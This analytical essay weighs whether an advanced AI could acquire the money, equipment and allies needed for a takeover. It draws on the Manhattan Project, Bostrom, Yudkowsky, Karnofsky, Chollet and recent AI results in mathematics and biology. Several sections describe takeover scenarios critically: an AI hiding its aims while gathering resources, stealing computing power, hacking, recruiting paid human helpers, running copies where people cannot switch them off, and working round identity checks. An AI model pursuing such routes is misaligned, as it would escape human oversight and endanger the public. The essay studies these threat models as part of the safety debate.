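Lee and Mukunda both rely on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. According to Mukunda, the United States tested the idea that intelligence is enough when it gathered Niels Bohr, Richard Feynman, J. Robert Oppenheimer and other famous physicists at Los Alamos. The laboratory designed the bombs but accounted for only a small part of the spending. The historian Alex Wellerstein's blog post *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) lists the costs to the end of 1945, and Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* has the same figures.

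| Part of the project | Purpose | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | enriching uranium | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington | producing plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Special materials | uranium, graphite, fluorine and others | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | designing the bombs | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | | $70 million | 4% |
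| Government overhead | | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | a backup for the reactors | $27 million | 1% |

According to Wellerstein, the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for about 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost. If Los Alamos had cost nothing, the total would have fallen only from $1.89 billion to about $1.82 billion. About half of the Los Alamos money seems to have gone on buildings and equipment, so the thinking itself accounted for even less of the total.

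The Manhattan Project employed around 130,000 people and used about 0.9 per cent of the country's electricity. Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) compares its $2 billion cost with the roughly $300 billion the United States spent on the whole war. The project also needed legal powers that no group of scientists has. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* says the government used a wartime law to take the land for the three main sites, giving some residents only thirty days to leave. Even unlimited money could not have bought a gram of plutonium in early 1941, because nobody had made that much yet.

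Wellerstein uses the same point to explain why Germany never came close to a bomb. It never moved from laboratory research to an industrial programme, though its physicists, despite their mistakes, were not very far behind in their understanding. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". In economists' terms, the scientists and the factories were complements.

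This is good evidence that a correct idea can be a long way from a working weapon. It is less clear that more intelligence would have made little difference. An input's share of the cost does not measure how much it matters, because better thinking can change what people need to buy. The government paid for several ways of making bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work. Hanford made enough plutonium for the test in New Mexico and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. A planner who had known in advance that plutonium would work could have skipped Oak Ridge's enrichment plants, which accounted for over half the cost, but would still have needed Hanford, which cost five times as much as Los Alamos.

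The project also took only about three years after the army took charge in 1942. That is evidence against a takeover within days by anyone who has to build such plants, but not evidence that a rise to power must take decades. Not every weapon needs so much industry, either. Enriching uranium takes enormous plants because the metal's two main forms are so hard to separate, while writing a program that breaks into computers requires nothing comparable.

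Lee is more interested in who held power afterwards. Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing helped win the war, but none gained much political power. Their work strengthened Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman, who understood far less physics and mathematics. Truman learned the details of the bomb only after he became president in April 1945, and by August he commanded it. Turing's codebreaking at Bletchley Park also depended on other people. Lee recalls in an earlier Understanding AI article, *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, that thousands of people worked there and that hundreds more built the codebreaking machines in several factories. He complains that stories about AI, like films about Turing, have too few characters.

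One objection is that these scientists were not trying to rule, so their not taking power is poor evidence about an AI that wants it. Most wanted their own side to win and were content to leave decisions to elected leaders. Some did try to influence how the government used their work, though. Szilard organised a petition against dropping the bomb on Japan without first offering terms, but it changed nothing. Oppenheimer later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and in 1954 the government took away his security clearance. In both cases the people who controlled the weapons and the institutions prevailed over people who understood the weapons better. But neither man used deception or force, whereas the AI in a takeover story does.

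The scientists also could not put copies of themselves in every office at Oak Ridge, or in the treasury and the army. An AI that could would depend on far fewer people for science, engineering and management, and its copies might keep a secret better than 130,000 employees. It would still need people or machines to pour the concrete and run the plants. Copying therefore removes much of the need for other minds, which is Lee's point about Turing's colleagues, but much less of the need for land, materials and construction work, which make up most of the table.

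### An inventor with fewer resources

Mukunda concludes that an advantage in thinking "isn't an army, a power grid, or a supply chain" and cannot build them overnight. He thinks intelligence achieves most where feedback is quick and clear, as in mathematics and programming. Yet in one of his own examples, people with few resources beat a rival who had many. Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, tried to build an aeroplane with $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. In 1903, the year the Wrights succeeded, his machine fell into the Potomac River because what had worked in his models did not work at full size.

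Mukunda tells the story to show the value of feedback, and it supports Kelly's claim that inventors need experiments, since the Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. It gives less support to Lee's claim about material disadvantage, because the Wrights, who were bicycle mechanics, overcame theirs partly by choosing experiments they could afford. The builders of Hanford didn't have that option. A lack of resources would therefore hold an AI back less if its project could be developed through affordable experiments, like the Wrights' aeroplane in 1903, than if it required large-scale construction, like the Hanford plutonium plant in 1943.

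## The reply that intelligence obtains the resources it lacks

People get money, equipment and allies largely by thinking. They find work, negotiate pay, decide whom to trust and plan what to buy next. An AI that did these things much better than people do could start with nothing and still acquire a great deal. This is the acquisition reply to Lee and the other critics. Its defenders can accept that power takes resources, and even that nobody can build a reactor by thought alone, because they count finding a laboratory and someone to pay for it as part of what an intelligent agent does.

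They give quite different accounts of how an AI would do this, and some of the accounts require much less intelligence than others.

### Earning, copying and reinvesting

Michael Anissimov, who had worked for the Singularity Institute, wrote *Think Twice* in January 2013. He reduces the dispute with Kelly to two questions: how much data a given mind needs to reach a given conclusion, and whether anyone can run experiments faster than humans usually do. He answers that existing data may hold more than people have noticed and that there are several ways to speed up experiments. These answers mostly concern science, but one passage is about resources.

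Anissimov points out that the six years of the Second World War produced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers, although the physical processes in experiments ran no faster than before. He guesses that innovation was three to four times as fast as in a similar period before the war. This is generous, since engineers already had working radar and a flying jet when the war began. He attributes the increase to military money, more trained scientists, harder work and bringing brilliant people together. He says an AI could do the same by amassing physical and social capital to use for research, copying itself thousands or millions of times, working without rest and linking its copies electronically.

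The wartime money came from governments that could tax and borrow. The example therefore shows what plentiful resources do for research, but not how a newcomer would get them. Anissimov writes that the AI would "amass" them but doesn't explain how.

He comes closer to an explanation when he quotes Muehlhauser and Salamon on "copy clans", or groups of copies of one AI that share the same goals. A person whose salary rises a hundredfold cannot buy a hundred times as many working hours in the day, but a copy clan can do so by paying for more computers, as long as its work divides into separate parts. If one copy becomes 10 per cent better at earning money from each dollar of rented hardware, the clan can replace all the others with copies of it, making the whole clan 10 per cent better. It can then invest the extra income in further improvements. No human worker or company can grow in quite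 this way, though the clan still has to find customers for a hundred times as much work.

### Whether intelligence can do much outside its situation

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued against this view in his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment, an upbringing and a culture as well as a brain, so improving the brain alone achieves little, much as a faster conveyor belt does not make a whole factory more productive. Like Grace, he notes that people with exceptionally high IQs do not have exceptional control over their circumstances, and he says that most human ability lies in civilisation's books, tools and institutions. He also says that many processes build on their own gains, as when having more money to invest makes it easier to earn more, but that other parts of the system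 become bottlenecks and competitors or other opposing forces appear.

Chollet does not deny that problem-solving can speed up, but he says in the podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential* that "no system exists in isolation" and that improving one part turns another into the bottleneck.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agrees that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, and says he knows of no major technical writer on the subject who thinks otherwise, but the amount need not be large. An AI given an octopus's body might take three days or three decades to learn to use it, and Chollet's principle does not settle which. Similarly, showing that an AI needs money does not show that it needs more than it could earn. This is a good answer to any argument from principle, but the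 amount of experience or resources needed could still be very large.

Yudkowsky also rejects the evidence about people with high IQs, which has the same weakness as Grace's earnings figures because human minds are all very similar. The cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets, and nobody should infer from this that humans cannot reach the Moon. He asks why an AI could not "eat the stock market" just because no human has. But discarding the human evidence does not provide evidence that an AI could. The chimpanzee comparison also supports him less than it seems to, because humans reached the Moon only after accumulating knowledge and equipment for many thousands of years, and for most of that time they had the same brains and no rockets. An AI could read that knowledge, but it would not inherit the equipment.

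Yudkowsky says that smart agents look for ways round bottlenecks and often succeed, and that this is why the world economy has kept growing exponentially instead of running out of wheat in 1200. But at 3 per cent a year, output takes about 23 years to double, so this growth shows that billions of people can get round shortages over decades.

Yudkowsky's own estimates allow for some lasting delay. He thinks that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same, progress might be only 50 times faster. By Amdahl's law, that means about 2 per cent of the work would not speed up. If the computers ran a thousand times faster and the human researchers did not, he thinks progress would probably be at most five times faster. Both figures are guesses, but they suggest that Yudkowsky disagrees with Chollet more about the size of the bottlenecks than about whether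 they exist.

Yudkowsky's most radical answer is that an AI might do without the human economy. If it could design a protein of any shape, he argues, it could build self-copying machinery and would then need little from human suppliers. The biochemist David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer, but his laboratory still depends on its suppliers. Yudkowsky has in mind a far more complete mastery of protein design than Baker's. Still, Baker's work suggests that designing a protein that folds correctly is far from building a machine that can replace an economy.

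### Abilities that convert into one another

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom lists six abilities that would matter most to an AI seeking power. He calls them "superpowers" and says what each could bring.

| Ability | What an AI could gain from it |
|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | the other abilities |
| Strategy | distant goals, even against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | human helpers, release from confinement |
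| Hacking | computing power, stolen money, control of equipment |
| Technology research | weapons, surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | money for influence, services and computers |

An AI need not start with all six. If it were good enough at programming, it could give itself the social skills it lacked. It could also steal computing power, use it to earn money, and pay people with the money. Guarding one route to a resource would give little protection, because the AI could take another. In Bostrom's takeover story, the AI hides its aims while it gathers what it needs, and acts openly only when nobody can stop it.

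But resources often lose much of their value when they are exchanged for others. Michael Bloomberg spent about a billion dollars of his own money on the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries and won only American Samoa. Money easily buys computing time, but it buys loyalty less easily and a reputation for honesty hardly at all. Bostrom's list shows which conversions are possible, but whether an AI can obtain the resources it lacks also depends on how much it has left after each one.

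In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story of this kind about an AI called Sable, which gathers money, computers and human helpers before anyone understands what it is doing. According to the *Resources for Chapter 6* page on the book's website, that chapter also addresses the objection that an AI is "stuck inside a computer". They answer that a computer on the internet is connected to people who will work for pay and to machines that accept instructions.

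*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page on the site, concedes that even a civilisation of brilliant minds must sometimes wait for results, but argues that such minds would notice the wait and work on shortening it. It cites the Human Genome Project, which planners expected to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. The project finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with improved methods and equipment. This late acceleration supports the argument, but the project still took thirteen years, and the researchers who sped it up had $2.7 billion to spend.

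### Very many AIs of ordinary ability

Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that even without superintelligence, AIs with roughly human skills would be a "civilization-level problem" if they were at least as numerous as humans and intent on taking power. He uses "defeat" literally in the original post on his blog, Cold Takes, to include people being "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained".

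The numbers come from the difference between the computing needed to train an AI and the computing needed to run it. Suppose training takes 10³⁰ calculations and one finished copy needs 10¹⁴ a second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could also run 300 million copies for one year. Karnofsky likewise expected that a developer could run hundreds of millions of copies for a year on the computers it had used for training. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, now makes a similar forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects the resources used for training to run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, though the response time of the physical world may limit them.

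This version avoids Grace's objection that a clever individual achieves little without a society, because the copies would be something like a society. They could divide up the work of earning money and recruiting allies, and set up a site with their own computers where people could not easily switch them off. They might also combine their thinking better than humans do. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky cites the chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of opponents who had coordinated their moves on an online forum. People pool their thoughts slowly, through speech and writing, and he expects AIs would not have this difficulty. But Lee's objection to chess comparisons also applies to this game, since both sides had the same pieces.

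Karnofsky's AIs also start with resources. Somebody built their data centre, pays for its electricity and can turn it off. Until the AIs secure other computers, their numbers depend on the people they mean to defeat. It is also hard to see how hundreds of millions of new workers would all find useful work within a year, since many industries have no quick way to use that much extra office work. If companies did put them to work everywhere, though, the AIs would have accounts, tools and trusted positions before they tried to seize anything.

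### Resources that people hand over

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025) predicts that people will hand over control to AI "willingly and enthusiastically", because doing so pays. The essay belongs to a series whose contributors speak for themselves and not for the institute. In 2016, for example, Google used an AI from its subsidiary DeepMind to cut the energy it used to cool its servers by 40 per cent. Customers tend to choose the best system they can afford, and the most capable system will be useful for the widest range of tasks. So if an AI becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity, it will probably be one that already runs much of the economy.

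The writer imagines two investment firms with equally good AIs. One employs a team to understand each recommended trade before making it. The other simply follows the AI's advice, makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns much more. On this argument, firms that insist on understanding their AI's advice lose to competitors. This is plausible if the AI is reliable, which the example assumes. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. Such losses give firms a selfish reason to keep checks, though possibly only those that protect their own money.

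Taking control back would be difficult as well. If a hospital's AI lets it save two hundred lives a week instead of one hundred, removing the AI would mean a hundred more deaths a week. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes in his honour. Critics protested at the cost and danger, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. The writer doubts that governments would agree to a much longer and more costly shutdown of AI while experts still disputed the threat.

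This account is the least open to the charge of assuming resources, because it explains where they come from. It is also slower, because the AI must wait for people to hand over control, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to take a long time to rebuild their work around AI. Running something for its owner is also different from being able to use it for other purposes. A bank clerk handles large sums every day but would usually be caught soon after taking them home. Some clerks do steal for years before anyone notices, however, and a bank can dismiss a clerk without closing, while a company that depends on an AI might not be able to remove it so easily.

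### Whether the reply is circular

The reply that intelligence can obtain the resources it lacks would be circular if every way of getting a resource required another resource first. An AI might need an account to earn money, an identity document to open the account, a human helper to get the document, and money to pay the helper. If it started with none of these, it could not get any of them merely by planning better.

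The reply avoids circularity if an AI can obtain resources by at least one route that requires almost nothing beyond what any working AI has, a computer and some way of sending messages. The AI might persuade someone to help for a share of later profits, find a flaw in other people's software, or be useful enough that its owner gives it an account. The last route clearly exists, since companies already give AI systems access to accounts and tools, so the reply is not circular for an AI with ordinary internet access. An AI that can only answer questions from one careful supervisor has a much harder start, because every route depends on that person.

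The reply can also become circular, as Bostrom's claim about invention does. Yudkowsky and Soares describe intelligence as the work of predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes, so a superintelligence is by definition good at obtaining resources. But under that definition, an AI's brilliance at mathematics and programming would not show that it was superintelligent, because it might still be poor at steering the world.

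### A thousand dollars that doubles every month

An AI that escapes the circle has its first resources, and obtaining the rest depends on growth. Suppose it starts with $1,000 and doubles its money every month. It has $1,024,000 after ten months, over a billion dollars after twenty, and $137 trillion after 37, which is more than the whole world produces in a year. The doubling must stop before then, and the dispute is over how soon.

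A copy clan could grow this way at first. If a copy costs $100 a month to run and earns $200, an AI that starts with ten copies can afford twenty the next month. By the tenth month it is running 5,120, which is not many for a worldwide market in programming or translation. By the twentieth it would need customers for over five million copies, and the price of their work would fall well before then.

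Competition could stop the growth much earlier. If the AI's developer sells access to the same model, any customer can run a copy for $100 and has no reason to pay the AI $200. The AI makes a good profit only if it is better than the systems its customers can buy, or if it has stolen its computing power. Investment is also limited by market depth, the amount a trader can buy or sell before the trade moves the price. The Medallion fund, one of the most successful in history, averaged about 66 per cent a year before fees over three decades. At that rate, $1,000 takes more than thirteen years to become a million. The fund's managers pay out profits to keep it at around $10 billion, because larger trades would reduce its returns.

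Another obstacle is that banks and most large exchanges have to verify who their customers are, and they look harder at bigger sums. An AI could work through a human partner or the partner's company, but the partner would want a share and would know something about the business. Rapid growth also attracts the attention of rivals, tax inspectors and the police, though attention does not always lead to action. In 2000, the analyst Harry Markopolos began warning American regulators about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, but it lasted until December 2008, when Madoff could no longer pay the customers who wanted their money back.

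Despite these limits, an AI that is better than its competitors could plausibly obtain its first million dollars, but the limits make a billion much harder to obtain, at least without help or theft. A million dollars would easily cover the laboratory orders and the hired helper in Yudkowsky's protein story, so lack of money is a poor objection to that part of it. The same sum would cover very little of the construction of a plant like Hanford.

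### What would count as evidence

A fair test would give many AIs a small sum and ordinary internet access, then count what each had a year later, after paying for its own computing. One spectacular success would prove little, because if a thousand AIs each bet everything on a fair coin once a month, about one of them would double its money ten times in a row. Typical results matter more, and so does whether more capable models do better with the same stake. If each generation acquired more than the last, even after people had begun trying to stop it, the acquisition reply would gain much support. If earnings levelled off while the models kept improving at everything else, that would favour Lee and Grace.

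Failures by present systems are weaker evidence than successes, since a later system might succeed where they failed. A test would also have to show whether an AI can turn money into equipment or dependable allies, because without either, an AI that earned a fortune in online trading would not be a threat to governments.

Some forecasts have molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft arriving a few years after AI research is automated. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* points out that hardly anyone estimates how much time and what resources an advanced AI would need to develop such technologies. Without these estimates, nobody can say whether a million dollars or a hundred billion would be enough.

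Interviewed by Collier in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposes a demanding standard for when AI has obtained the resources it needs. "Self-sufficient" AI systems would have their own factories, mines, chip plants and robots, and could keep growing if every human died. An AI might overpower people before reaching that point, but if it killed them all, nobody would be left to repair its power stations.

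## How much can be inferred from data that already exist

An AI that could work out what it needed from published papers and recorded measurements would have less to buy, steal or build, and much less waiting to do. It could do without many of the laboratories and helpers that critics say are taken for granted in takeover stories. Kelly denied that any reader, however intelligent, could solve a problem like ageing from the existing literature. Four months before Kelly coined "thinkism", Yudkowsky had argued that people badly underestimate how much a mind could learn from very little data.

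### A message from the stars

Yudkowsky's parable *That Alien Message* (May 2008) is set in a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars across the galaxy begin to brighten and dim, one each second. Over a month and a half, the flickers spell out about four million binary digits, and people realise that the digits form a grid. After years of work, two theories remain. One treats the grid as a picture of objects in five-dimensional space, and the other as a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change according to fixed rules. A second grid arrives ten years after the first, and its first 128 digits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory.

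Humans infer much of the physics of the senders' universe, persuade the senders to give them internet access, and order the equivalent of custom proteins from the equivalent of online laboratories. This takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans. The slow senders represent humanity, and the fast, clever humans represent an AI.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data extremely inefficiently. He says a superintelligence connected to a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the time it had seen three frames of a falling apple. The theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". He thinks a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

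The plot partly supports Kelly, however. Most of a brilliant civilisation works on the first grid for years and cannot choose between two theories until more data arrive. The third grid then forces a major revision of the winning theory. The humans also read the senders' physics papers, so they benefit from experiments that others ran.

### Bayes' rule and the limit on inference

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a given amount of data, but he thinks it lies far beyond anything humans have achieved. The limit follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For two competing hypotheses, it is:

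posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the relative probability of the two hypotheses before the data come in, and the posterior odds are their relative probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting these data if the first hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of getting them if the second is true. If the prior odds are 1 to 4 and the likelihood ratio is 10, the posterior odds are 10 to 4, so the first hypothesis is now more probable than the second.

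If both hypotheses predict the data equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4. No number of further observations of the same kind would change the odds, and neither would more thought about the same comparison. But thinking may reveal that the two hypotheses make different predictions about something nobody had calculated, or that an old measurement is relevant to the question. It may also show that one hypothesis is simpler than it looked, which is a reason to change the prior odds.

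The same formula explains why a superintelligence might get much more from old data than people do. A human would probably ignore an observation with a likelihood ratio of 1.01 because it barely changes the odds, but a thousand independent observations of that strength multiply the odds by about 21,000. Yudkowsky also points out that one extra binary digit, or bit, can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. At that rate, twenty bits could single out one possibility among a million, and a webcam produces millions of bits a second.

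Most of those bits are useless, though. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist who examined the apple example in 2023, notes that a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on shows very little. If an apple has fallen at a steady acceleration for twenty frames, the twenty-first adds little information. Yudkowsky allows for this. He says that a redundant message holds no more information than its compressed version. His ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis a computer could express, gives more weight to the simpler ones and updates on all the evidence. This needs infinite computing power, so the ideal reasoner's performance is an upper limit and tells us little about how close a real machine could get.

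### The falling apple

General relativity and Newton's theory predict slightly different accelerations for an apple falling near the ground. The fractional difference is about *GM*/(*Rc*²), where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* and *R* are the Earth's mass and radius, and *c* is the speed of light. This is roughly 7 parts in 10 billion. Over a fall of one metre, it amounts to 0.7 nanometres, the width of a few atoms. If each pixel of the webcam covers a millimetre of the scene, the difference is more than a million times smaller than a pixel.

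Averaging many measurements can reveal things smaller than a pixel, but the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of measurements. The webcam would need about two trillion independent measurements, or over 2,000 years of video at 30 frames a second with one measurement per frame. Even that would not help, because a slightly heavier Earth would add the same tiny amount to the acceleration under Newton's theory, and the AI has no other way to weigh the Earth.

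titotal argues that the AI would struggle even to arrive at Newton's theory, which holds that all masses attract one another. Two apples falling side by side on video do not visibly approach each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and hang half a metre apart in empty space, each moves about a nanometre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure for their acceleration is about ten times too small, which makes no difference to the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times as much force. More video would not necessarily solve this problem, because the presence of two apples might change the flow of air in a way that draws them together, and an error that always points the same way does not average out. In 1798 Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between objects in a room, but he used a lead ball of about 160 kilograms and a delicate balance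 that he shielded from draughts.

The AI could also explain the fall by supposing that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. titotal offers the spaceship as an alternative to gravity, but it is close to the idea that led Einstein towards general relativity. In 1907 he realised that a person in a closed room could not tell gravity from acceleration. This makes it more believable that a superintelligence would think of general relativity. Einstein still needed eight more years to complete the theory, and he already knew about electromagnetism and the speed of light, which nobody can learn from three frames of a falling apple.

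Defenders of Yudkowsky's example can argue that Einstein's equations are short once one knows the mathematics, so a reasoner that favours simple laws might rank them highly without any direct evidence. But "everything falls with the same constant acceleration" is simpler still and fits the video just as well. titotal also asked readers to study a picture of an apple and one of some grass, then revealed that both came from computer animations whose programs contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's.

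Yudkowsky's hedged claim is therefore more defensible than the version titotal attacks, in which the AI assigns general relativity a "decently high likelihood". A mind that had explored enough mathematics might well have the theory on a list of possibilities, but it would have no reason to prefer it to thousands of others on the list. titotal compares this to a monkey typing out Newton's equations by chance. The comparison is a little harsh, because someone who knows which theories are possible can work out which observation would distinguish them, and make that one first. So intelligence can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed, though some are still necessary.

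titotal admits that no real AI would have so little to go on. A modern system has read about Cavendish's balance and the orbit of Mercury, which drifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory allows. For an AI with access to the world's libraries, the limits of a webcam hardly matter. It matters much more how many discoveries people have missed in the records they already keep.

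### Overlooked discoveries

Anissimov's *Think Twice* collects cases in which people seem to have had everything they needed for an invention except the idea. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. A lens from the Assyrian palace at Nimrud is at least 2,700 years old, yet nobody described cells until 1665. Anissimov also asks why vaccination took so long when Indian doctors had long known about inoculation. He gives two different dates for the Indian text he cites, first the eighth century and then about 750 BC.

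These cases show that people can overlook a good idea for centuries. They are weaker evidence about inference from data, because people could have cloth and fire without having data that showed a balloon would fly. The Montgolfier brothers found out by building balloons, and they sent up animals before people. The lenses fit Kelly's view at least as well as Anissimov's, since Kelly himself cites the microscope. Anissimov also chose his examples knowing that the inventions worked. Ancient engineers had the materials for flapping wings too, but more thought would not have made those wings fly.

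Anissimov's other example is a study in which half of the participants recognised a portrait of Napoleon that measured only 6 by 7 pixels, which he says can be specified in about 168 bits. He suggests that scientific breakthroughs might likewise take much less data than we suppose. But the participants already knew what Napoleon looked like, so they only had to pick him out from the faces they remembered. Twenty bits can in principle identify one face among a million. Someone who had never seen a picture of him could not have named him from the portrait. The experiment shows that a little data can be enough for someone who already knows a lot, which may be encouraging for an AI that has read nearly everything, but it does not show that the AI could do without that knowledge.

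In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed two sets of medical papers that did not refer to each other. Some researchers had studied Raynaud's disease, in which cold or stress cuts off the blood supply to the fingers and toes, and found that patients tended to have thick blood, sticky platelets and blood vessels that narrowed too readily. Others had found that fish oil made blood thinner, platelets less sticky and vessels less prone to narrow. Without medical training or laboratory work, Swanson combined these findings in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* and proposed that fish oil might help patients with the disease.

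Three years later, doctors reported a controlled trial with 32 patients. Fish oil delayed attacks in people whose Raynaud's had no underlying cause, but not when another disease caused it. Swanson had been right about some patients and not others, and nobody could have known which from his argument. In 1988 he published a similar paper that linked magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven neglected connections.

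Swanson searched by hand, with the help of early databases, and looked at a tiny part of the literature. There are now tens of millions of biomedical papers. The number of possible pairs of topics grows with the square of the number of topics, so a hundred thousand topics make about five billion pairs. No human could check them all, but a large number of AIs might, and it would be surprising if they found nothing. They would also find many plausible connections that turn out to be false, and somebody would have to test the best ones on patients.

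Particle physics has the opposite problem, with far more theories than data to test them. In December 2015, two teams at CERN's Large Hadron Collider reported a small excess of photon pairs that might have come from an unknown particle. Within eight months, theorists had written more than 500 papers to explain it. Many of the explanations fitted the measurements about equally well, so more theorists could only have added more explanations. In August 2016, the teams announced that the excess had disappeared when they collected more data, so it had been a statistical fluke. A superintelligence might have been more suspicious of it from the start, but it could not have known what the next collisions would show.

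Kelly's claim about existing data is thus true of some problems and false of others, and biology seems to contain both kinds. The literature is so large and scattered that much in it must have gone unnoticed, but cells are complicated enough that a good argument from the literature is often wrong.

### AI and mathematics

The most impressive recent results from AI are in mathematics, where this difficulty does not arise. Mathematicians work out what follows from axioms, which requires no observations.

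The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about ninety years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can, produced by an internal AI system and presented in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), as many as 10,000 agents worked at once for about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars in computing. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, though it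 allowed for further scrutiny.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, said three days later that the problem had "apparently been settled". It will not decide on an award until a solution has been in print for at least two years. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that OpenAI's fluid blows up with the help of an outside force, which Clay's rules allow. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge claimed a blow-up without one, but did not at first release a data file that others need to check a key step.

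In October OpenAI released more than 700 further papers on hundreds of problems (Hindustan Times, *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*). Many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the papers without them could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026), so it is too early to count them all as established.

The best-checked result is a more recent one, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude, and released it on 20 November. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, specialists certified it as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code proves the actual hypothesis and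 not a similar one, and several independent programs accepted the proof. Alpöge admits he does not yet understand all of it.

Computers had already confirmed the hypothesis for trillions of cases, but checking cases could not settle it because there are infinitely many. Thinking did settle it, which is the reverse of what happened with the photon pairs at CERN. The result also shows that clever people can fail to solve a problem for generations and more thinking can still solve it. This is evidence against critics who cite long-unsolved problems as proof that thinking can achieve no more.

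It is weak evidence about empirical science, however. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't establish how real water behaves. Real water never moves infinitely fast, so if the equations predict that it does, they no longer describe it fully, and physicists need some other way to find out what happens. Mathematicians can also use Lean to check a proof reliably and almost immediately. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable. An AI can discard a thousand wrong proofs in hours, but ruling out a thousand wrong drugs would take years of trials.

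### AI and biology

Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, is a group of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank scientific hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between many species of bacteria, a question his laboratory had spent about a decade on. His team had found that the DNA borrows tails from various viruses that infect bacteria, but had not yet published this. After two days, the co-scientist ranked the same explanation first.

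Penadés was astonished and asked Google whether it had access to his computer, which it did not. *New Scientist* later reported that his team had published a paper in 2023 on how these pieces of DNA steal viral tails, and that the co-scientist had been given it. Penadés told the magazine that all the parts of the answer were in print, but in different places. The result is therefore less surprising, and very like Swanson's. The system also offered four other hypotheses, which Penadés considered sensible, and one of them was new to him. He knew that the top one was right because his laboratory had done the experiments, and without them he would have had five good hypotheses still to test.

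In September 2026, Anthropic made a bolder claim in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, which describes how Claude searched DNA data for unusual enzymes with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search. They picked out 3,500 enzymes of a type that copies RNA into DNA, and Anthropic then narrowed these to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in the group.

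Amodei suspects that the system could be a new way of editing genes, but its function is unknown. The work has not been peer reviewed, and outside scientists called it interesting but preliminary. Anthropic has built a laboratory to test such findings, which suggests that it does not expect Claude to settle them by reading DNA sequences.

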